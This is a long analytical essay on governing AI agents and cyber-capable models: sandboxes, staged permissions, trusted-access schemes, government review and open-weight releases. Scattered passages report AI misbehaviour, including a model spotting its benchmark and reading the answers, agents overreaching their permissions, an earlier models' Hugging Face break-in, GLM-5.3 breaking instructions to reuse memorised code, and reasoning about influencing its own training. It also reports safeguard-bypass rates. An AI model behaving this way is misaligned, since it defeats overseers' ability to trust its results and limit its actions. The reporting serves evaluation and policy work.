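Firms quickly restricted OpenClaw. In January, the head of a start-up told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and work accounts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their regular work laptops. In February, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). Kakao's notice, quoted in Open Source For You's *China And South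 Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*, covered the corporate network and work devices. An employee could still run the agent at home and give it work files, and the firm might never know.

China restricted and promoted OpenClaw at the same time. Its industry ministry first warned about insecure installations without banning them. The Star reported that in March, state-owned enterprises and government agencies received notices about using OpenClaw on office computers. Some banned the software, others required approval first, and several told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Meanwhile, the country's biggest cloud companies offered their own versions. Fortune (2026) reported that a district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies, and that Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for advances that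 used OpenClaw. Stricter rules for a state bank make some sense because it holds other people's data, while a start-up founder mostly risks her own.

Companies also began to sell safer versions of OpenClaw (Palazzolo, *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*), and the project itself followed in September. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) acknowledges that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default, and announces a free version with sandboxing, detailed permissions and records for auditors. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing it internally, and Lin considered it ready for internal pilots. Lin gives no figures on how many bans there are, and nobody seems to have measured how many people obeyed them. The version designed for employers took most of a year to appear, though users had taken up the agent within weeks.

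### When a regulator runs the sandbox

A firm's own sandbox can't help with an experiment that might break the law. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision and, in some schemes, under relaxed rules.

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A firm and the authority running the sandbox agree on a plan for what the firm will test, for how long and with which safeguards. The authority gives guidance during the test and can stop it if serious risks emerge that the firm can't reduce. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. If the firm follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities won't fine it for breaches of the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes to others.

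The Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this deadline to 2 August 2027, and to postpone the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Firms therefore have more time but less reason to join early, because protection from fines is worth little before the duties apply. Guidance may be a better reason to join. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention sorting claims, so an insurer whose agent sorts claims could use the sandbox to find out how the authority would treat it.

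Since 2024, Utah has gone further by letting its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that suspend or soften particular state rules for one firm, initially for up to a year. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew that class by itself.

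The oldest evidence comes from British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016. Firms tested products on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards agreed in advance. In the first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50 and 41 went on to test. The FCA's 2017 review reported that about 90 percent of the firms in the first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch. This is encouraging, but the FCA chose the firms and was assessing its own scheme.

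In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche made a more careful comparison, tracking firms' fundraising before and after they entered the sandbox against that of firms that had not entered. Entrants raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The FCA may have picked firms that were about to do well anyway, although comparing each firm with its own past partly corrects for this. The larger limitation is that the study measures money raised. Investors may value a regulator's attention whether or not the test makes customers safer, so the result doesn't show that a sandbox catches dangerous products.

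### Does good behaviour in a sandbox carry over?

A sandbox may reveal little about real use because its data is tidier, its users are volunteers and nobody's money is at stake. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic has seen one of its models identify the benchmark it was being tested on and access the answers. The online services that an agent uses can change after the test.

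These problems mostly make results look too good, so bad results deserve more trust than good ones. If the claims agent misreads a third of the masked claims, it is unlikely to do better with live ones, but sorting them all correctly would show only that a live trial is worth the risk.

Following up with a small live trial, as Utah does, addresses the complaint about tidy data and volunteers, but the trial may be too small to catch uncommon errors. Suppose the prescription AI makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 renewals. The chance that 250 reviewed renewals contain no such mistake is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If 20 classes of drug each had this error rate and 250 reviews, one or two would probably pass with a perfect record. If the claims agent wrongly sent 1 genuine claim in 500 to the fraud queue, the team would have to check about 1,500 genuine claims for a 95 percent chance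 of seeing even one such error.

The live trial should therefore be large enough to catch the errors that matter, and the checks should continue at a lower rate after it ends. The team should repeat its sandbox tests whenever the model or a connected service changes, which takes little work if it has kept the test claims.

### Signs that the sandbox is failing

Low use is the easiest sign to spot that a sandbox isn't working for people. The technology department should measure sandbox users as a share of everyone who uses agents, because 30 users would be most of a team of 40 but very few in a firm of 5,000. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often its network limits block or interrupt people. If a dozen claims handlers try to reach the same repair-cost website in a month, the department can review the site once and add it to the list of allowed sites.

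Sometimes people use the sandbox but no experiment moves beyond it. The ideas may have been bad, which is useful to learn. But if teams start 40 experiments in a year, judge 15 of them useful and get a decision on only two, people will stop bringing ideas. Each experiment should have an end date and a named person who must then decide whether to drop it, extend it or try it on live work.

The most worrying sign is that sandbox sessions fall while the firm's network records show no drop in AI use, because people have moved their work outside the sandbox. The sandbox will also block fewer connections, so a manager who watches only its logs may conclude that everything has become safer. She would learn more by asking the last few people who stopped using it what they use now, and she could offer to fix whatever made them leave.

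## Widening permissions in stages

An experiment that goes well in a sandbox eventually has to leave it, and widening its permissions gradually is safer than widening them all at once. Staged permissions widen as people show who they are, what they need or how well things have gone so far.

Limits on people, which control who may use which model, are separate from limits on agents, which control what an agent may do without asking. A verified security expert might use a very powerful model through an agent that can only read files, while a beginner might let an ordinary model delete anything on her laptop. Limits on people mostly guard against deliberate harm, and limits on agents mostly guard against accidents. An organisation needs both, because someone who has passed an identity check can still run an agent carelessly.

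### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and released the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of any. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

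The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it could last only while few people were able to build such a model. OpenAI also couldn't take back a version once people had downloaded it. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. The researcher Toby Shevlane later named this structured access. The developer can see how people use the model, close an account, or let one person do something it blocks for another.

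### How OpenAI vets cyber defenders

Trusted access builds on that last possibility by giving verified users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The 2026 schemes mostly concern cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has copied someone else's program. Because refusing would hinder the programmer and complying would help the thief, OpenAI decided to consider the person as well as the request.

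The scheme began as a pilot in February 2026, with automatic identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only level for teams that needed more permissive models. According to Willison (2026), individuals send a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would widen the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, for those who passed the strictest checks.

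By May, there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Access | Who gets it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals when they look for flaws, analyse malware or test fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, including for mock attacks on systems they have permission to test |

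OpenAI showed the difference with a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. When someone asked for a working attack, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool for checking whether a system was vulnerable. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack but wouldn't aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for aiming the attack at a live website and tried it on a local test system.

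An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are criminals, and the checks stop 15, so five get in. That may be tolerable if the model only saves them a few hours, especially as they have left a copy of their ID. If the model would let one person break into thousands of companies, even one criminal is too many. It therefore makes sense to check fewer people more thoroughly as the model's abilities grow.

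Vetting also makes an approved account worth stealing. From June, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login. It continued to block verified defenders from some activities, such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

At first, the top level mostly offered permission. OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it claims does better than its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*), so defenders outside the top level now lack some of the capability as well as the permission.

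### What the scheme has achieved and what it costs users

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, its officials told reporters that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, written exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, and found a critical flaw in Brotli, a popular program for compressing data. OpenAI said it had reported all the flaws to the software's owners, who had fixed them.

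These numbers show what the model can do, and the fixes protect people who never applied for access. But the numbers don't show how much of this depended on giving outsiders access, or how many of the people OpenAI verified later misused the model, and anyone judging the scheme would need both figures.

Users give up some privacy to get access. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers whose work it can't see, including those whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. In the autumn it sorted its security customers into Daybreak Blue, for finding and fixing flaws, and Daybreak Red, for mock attacks. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Members were angry because they thought OpenAI would use their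 work to compete with them. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data only to prevent misuse.

The security reason is good, since a developer that can't see what people do with a dangerous model can't tell when to stop them. But a researcher who has spent a month on an unusual method may choose a weaker model that nobody monitors. OpenAI would have done better to state separately what it keeps for safety, who may read it and what it will never use for training.

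Permission is also of little use to someone who can't pay. These models need a lot of computing power, so searching a large program can be expensive. In February, OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. By September it was offering $1 billion, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

### Anthropic's shorter list

Anthropic was more cautious. In April 2026, it judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release, and gave it to only about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. Fouad Matin of OpenAI responded in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

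A short list can still protect many people if it contains the right organisations. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, whereas a bank that fixes its own website mostly helps its customers. A developer with 40 places to give out should therefore start with the organisations whose software the most people depend on. However, the organisations on a short list might never look at specialised software, such as the program that controls a small town's water pumps.

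By June, Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. It also released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models. Fable 5 requests about some risky topics in cybersecurity or biology went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management for research admitted that this would also reroute some legitimate security work.

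Sending a request to a weaker model interrupts an experiment less than refusing the request. A student who asks how a famous computer virus spread will probably get a good answer from the older model. A professional looking for a subtle flaw may get a worse one, and she can't tell what the stronger model would have found, so it matters to her whether she can apply for more access. In June, Anthropic was still working on a formal trusted access scheme and had given no date for it.

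### When the government joins in

The US government also began to influence these choices in June. On the 2nd, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and the government helps to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence.

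The 30 days come before the partners' turn, so the public could wait a good deal longer.

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ready before the agencies had worked out the details. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, according to Quartz (2026). The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers.

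Whether this amounted to approval is disputed. A White House official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That is formally true, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 after a government directive, and a firm in that position would find it hard to refuse a polite request.

OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making it permanent. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process both could reuse.

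The same announcement contains part of the case for government review. In tests on two browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. Government reviewers may also know about ongoing attacks that a company doesn't know about. A company that hopes to earn money from a model also has a reason to trust its own reassuring test results. If several companies each decide alone, the unilateralist's curse applies too.

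A 13-day delay benefits everyone if the first customers use it to find and fix flaws in software that everyone runs. If they only strengthen their own networks, everyone else waits 13 days for no benefit, and attackers may be using some other model in the meantime. A short delay before releasing an unusually capable model seems reasonable to me. The case is much weaker for making delays routine with no deadline or published standard, which is what OpenAI was worried about.

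The public can't yet judge whether the finished process avoids this. The administration completed its framework at the start of August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House had shown it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. GPT-5.6 Sol has been on general sale since July, and OpenAI also released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

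### Who should choose the defenders?

If two security firms compete for the same clients and only one has access to a developer's best model, that firm might find 30 flaws in a client's network in a week while the other finds five. By next year, the firm without access may have lost most of its clients, and it can't tell whether the developer turned it down because it was risky, unimportant or badly connected. Axios calls the developers "kingmakers" for this reason, and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

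OpenAI shares some of this worry. It has argued that deciding centrally who may defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, and that objective checks should replace personal judgement over time. But OpenAI writes those checks, and it still chose a small group to get GPT-6 Cyber first. It now makes choices about governments' access too. According to its announcement, it offered Ukraine its security tools in September. Three months earlier, the US government had vetted OpenAI's customers.

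Four employees of the cable company Comcast argue for public rules in a paper published by Aspen Digital. They point out that no developer knows all the software that phone networks, power stations and banks run on, so a private list will have gaps. Secret choices can also distort competition, and a rapid release can uncover flaws faster than anyone can fix them. They want a public framework to settle who is eligible, what participants must do in return, the order in which access widens, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the rules. Comcast would probably benefit from rules that favour infrastructure operators, but a small water company would also benefit from knowing how to apply.

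Letting the government choose doesn't remove the problem. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Companies also can't tell what would make them trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres, funded by the government rather than by developers, assess the tests. It also proposes that the national standards institute publish criteria for partners based on what they do.

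Published criteria are most useful to impostors when they are easy to fake, such as a stated concern for security. A criminal would find it much harder to pretend to maintain a program that a million people use. Developers and governments can publish requirements that are hard to fake and keep quiet about how they detect fraud.

### What an agent may do without asking

An employer usually has little say over who gets GPT-6 Cyber, but it can decide what its own agents may do. Suppose the accounts team at a wholesaler wants an agent to handle the 30 invoices that arrive from suppliers each day. The team can choose from at least five levels:

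| Level | What the agent may do | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read invoices and point out odd ones | Makes every payment |
| Draft | Fill in the payment forms | Checks and sends each payment |
| Ask each time | Send a payment once the clerk approves it | Answers 30 prompts a day |
| Act within limits | Pay known suppliers up to $200 and ask about the rest | Answers a few prompts and checks a sample of payments |
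| Unattended | Pay every invoice | Reads a weekly report |

Drafting requires more of the clerk's attention than asking does, although the two look almost the same. She has to open the form to send a draft, so she will probably see the amount, whereas she can answer a prompt with just a click. The biggest change comes when the agent starts to act within limits, because a mistaken payment can then leave the bank before anyone has seen it.

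One agent can have different permission levels for different actions. This one could read bank statements unattended, ask before paying a new supplier, and be barred from changing a supplier's bank details. A common fraud is to send a genuine-looking invoice with a new account number, so the clerk should phone the supplier before she changes the details herself.

These limits, like a sandbox's spending cap, belong in the bank account or payment system as well as in the agent's instructions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had meant to allow. Training can reduce this problem. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of its earlier models' break-in at Hugging Face to teach it to leave alone whatever its user had put off limits.

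### Why people stop reading the prompts

Having an agent ask for approval before each action may be the safest approach for the first few days. But after a week of harmless requests, most people approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

Suppose an agent shows its user 50 permission prompts a day and she reads 5 of them. If the dangerous prompts are scattered at random, she will miss about 90 percent of them. If a sandbox makes 45 of the prompts unnecessary, because the actions they cover can't affect anything outside it, she can read all 5 remaining prompts in the same time as before.

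She may read a prompt and still miss the danger. If she recognises 80 percent of the dangerous prompts she reads, she would have stopped 8 percent of them before the change and would stop 80 percent after it. That is still a tenfold improvement, but it depends on removing the right 45 prompts. If an action behind one of them could do damage after all, nobody will be asked to approve it.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of the permission prompts they saw. Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, and at this rate someone who sees 50 prompts a day still refuses three or four, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But a person who expects to say yes so often will find it hard to keep paying attention. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 percent, which would leave this user with 8 a day.

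Many people turn the prompts off instead. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble. That can work for a programmer, who can usually restore yesterday's code. It would work less well for the accounts clerk, who can't stop a payment that has already gone out. The comparison may also make automatic approval look safer than it is, since people whose agents caused a disaster early on may have quit before becoming experienced.

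A second AI model can answer the permission prompts. Anthropic tested such a reviewer for Claude Code and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At 50 actions a day, that is about one needless interruption every working week. It also missed 17 percent of the real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The test included only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

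The automatic reviewer does far better than a tired user who misses 90 percent of dangers, and about as well as one who reads everything and recognises four in five. Its accuracy doesn't fall through boredom, but it may repeat a mistake whenever the same situation occurs, and an attacker who finds that mistake can exploit it repeatedly. It makes sense to let the reviewer decide on actions that someone can undo and have a person decide on the rest. The agent also has to accept the reviewer's refusals and not try to bypass them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects automatic review and warnings.

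### When to move up

An agent should earn each new permission with results that someone has actually checked. As with the live trial of the claims agent, it takes many checked results to rule out a rare mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below *r*, the team needs a clean run of about

*n* = 3 / *r*.

The invoice agent needs about 600 correct payments in a row as evidence that its error rate is below 1 in 200, which takes 20 working days at 30 invoices a day. Approvals that the clerk clicked through without reading don't count, because they show only that nobody complained.

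The result also helps the firm set the agent's payment limit. Suppose the clerk spends an hour a day answering prompts, which costs the firm $40. After 600 clean payments, the agent may still get 1 in 200 wrong. If it makes 30 payments a day of up to $500 each without approval, and the firm loses the full amount of each wrong one, the average loss could be up to 30 × $500 / 200 = $75 a day, which is more than the clerk's time costs. With a $200 limit, the average loss would be at most $30 a day, so the firm would save money by letting the agent pay alone. After 1,500 clean payments, the error rate is probably below 1 in 500, and the firm could raise the limit to $500 for the same $30.

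An agent's record on small payments is a weaker guide to how it will handle large ones. Criminals may not bother to forge a $150 invoice, but they will try harder once the agent can pay $5,000. The team should therefore test the agent on some forged large invoices before raising its limit, and widen its permissions for one type of action at a time.

Before giving a person more access, a developer can ask who she is, which systems she has permission to test, how well she protects her account and what she has done with the access she already has. There should be a level that new researchers can reach without a track record, because otherwise only established firms will ever qualify.

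### Moving down and appealing

The agent should need evidence to move up a level, but a reasonable suspicion should be enough to move it down. It should lose a level when it acts outside its limits, when the developer changes the underlying model, or when the employee responsible for it leaves and nobody takes over. Anyone on the accounts team should be able to lower its level immediately. If the agent only drops to drafting, the team keeps most of the benefit while somebody investigates.

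OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 take a similar approach with people. When an automatic check finds a possible violation in a risky area, the model may pause while a larger model reads the conversation. If the answer breaks the rules, the user doesn't get it. OpenAI may then look at the account's other conversations, because 40 alarming questions about the same company's network may be much stronger evidence of misuse than one. Looking at this history gives honest researchers some protection against losing access over a single misunderstanding.

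She also needs a way to appeal. When the ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked a security request, it suggested that the user rephrase it or apply for trusted access. That helps people who were at the wrong level, but not someone whose application OpenAI has already refused. In a proper appeal, she would learn the general reason for the refusal, and someone who didn't make the original decision would review it by a set deadline, because a hospital under attack can't wait a month. In the meantime, the developer could give the hospital access for its own systems only, with closer monitoring.

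Appeals also require a known standard. A company that the White House leaves off its list of trusted partners can hardly argue that it meets criteria it has never seen. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership has nonetheless become highly desirable.

### How to tell that the stages aren't working

The firm can check how quickly the clerk answers prompts. If she answers most of them within two seconds, she isn't reading them. The technology department can also mix in a few test prompts, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist, and count how many she approves. If she approves eight out of ten, the firm should cut the number of prompts before blaming her.

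A firm can also learn from how many agents are at each level. If 190 of its 200 agents still ask for approval each time after a year, the requirements for moving up are probably too strict, or nobody has time to check the results. If agents move up every month and none ever moves down, it is more likely that nobody is checking the results than that the agents are all excellent.

A developer running a trusted access scheme should track how often appeals succeed. If it reverses 60 of 100 appealed refusals, its first check is turning away too many honest people. A low number of reversals is harder to interpret, because people may not have bothered to appeal. The developer should also track what share of the attacks it detects come from verified accounts. If verified users are 1 percent of all users but carry out 10 percent of those attacks, criminals have learned to pass the check or to steal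 accounts from people who did.

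## Governing open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Staged permissions work only if someone can revoke them. A developer gives up that power when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People can then run a copy without applying for trusted access or telling the developer.

Suppose a developer releases a model in March and learns in April that it is good at attacking hospital software. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, the developer could look for users who had asked about such attacks, close their accounts, block the requests or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The developer can publish a safer version, but honest users may not install it and criminals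 won't want to.

Users can also change their copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. CFG cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further on their own data, and that standard tests often miss the change.

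The same permanence attracts honest users, because no provider can change or withdraw the model they rely on. A team that wrote rules for its agent in January will still have the same model in June. Users can also keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing.

### How many people use open-weight models

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because privately run copies don't send usage data to anyone. According to CFG, the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded that July were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. GitHub, where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. These figures can't be converted into a number of users, because an automated system can download the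 same model a thousand times and a single download can serve a whole hospital.

Most of the 200,000 models probably matter very little. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes adoption as extremely concentrated, with only the most successful models being adopted at all. This helps evaluators, who can test a handful of models thoroughly but not thousands.

Prices suggest that the leading models have many paying users. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) attributes price cuts by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August 2026 to competition from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Yicai, the business site that published the article, also ran a headline that month saying that DeepSeek's models received three times as many calls as OpenAI's. Such rankings often come from marketplaces where programmers rent many companies' models. They would leave out people who use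 ChatGPT directly and people who run DeepSeek on their own machines.

Many people use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, often the developer itself. The host can still monitor these customers and close their accounts, but people who want to avoid that control can run the published weights themselves.

### How far they trail closed models

Several groups, including AISI and the research group Epoch AI, have estimated the lag, meaning how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model does equally well. Epoch AI lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses a general index of ability, while *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 public and private tests.

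| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 2 to 3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

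The private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, since public test material can end up in a model's training data. The direction of change is unclear, because AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch's for general ability rose slightly.

Release dates can also understate the gap between American and Chinese models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier largely because they release new models faster. If an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, a Chinese model that matches it in August appears to be four months behind, although the real gap is seven.

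### What outsiders discover

Some studies require access to a model's weights. Anthropic had added patterns called steering vectors to a model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested. AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that vectors built from unrelated material, such as where books were placed, changed how often the model resorted to blackmail as much as the vectors meant to reduce test awareness did. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, the original kind of test is harder to interpret than it seemed, and outsiders learned this because they could look inside a comparable model.

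*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested the published version of a later model, GLM-5.3, by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code for it to find. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful attempts the researchers examined. When they forbade the model to reproduce memorized code, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. An employer who checked only the answers would not have noticed that the model was breaking its instructions.

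In October 2026, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, also found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect future training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it may reason that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training.

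This is weaker evidence for publishing weights than it first appears. Højmark and Newman noticed the behaviour while reading transcripts of standard tests, which requires access to the model's reasoning but not necessarily its weights. A developer that keeps its weights private could still give outsiders such transcripts. Højmark and Newman also argue that researchers need to study this behaviour throughout training, and a finished model doesn't allow that. Open weights do let anyone repeat the tests on the same model, even after the developer has replaced it.

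Open models also help people find flaws in other software. Z.ai worked with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University's and Tencent's, to search 269 software projects. 吕 reports that they found 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them medium or high severity, and have been submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. These are the company's own figures and don't show how many flaws the software's owners have fixed.

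### What evaluators found dangerous

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (DeepLearning.AI, August 2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than its designers had aimed for. On a test of writing working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute later also found that this ability had more than doubled.

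Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, each requiring many connected steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Epoch AI ran a test closer to real crime, using security fixes for Firefox. The browser's developers publish some fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw in the old version. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

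Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which would benefit from restrictions on free competitors, but SaferAI, a nonprofit without that interest, also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

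Fasano and colleagues liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, because both can build complete attacks by themselves, but that doesn't mean they are equally good at it. If Epoch counts its lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model roughly matches the best closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

Results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, were more reassuring. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a joint British and American test, the model achieved none of the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts on browser software, whereas the best closed models averaged 20. But in one of ten tries, it completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Real companies may be harder targets, since the simulated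 network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### The controls that remain

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. The developer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and test what the model can do without them. Even then, a test may miss abilities that users later add with better tools or more training. The results also have to arrive early enough to affect the release decision. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July, which left four days to act on them.

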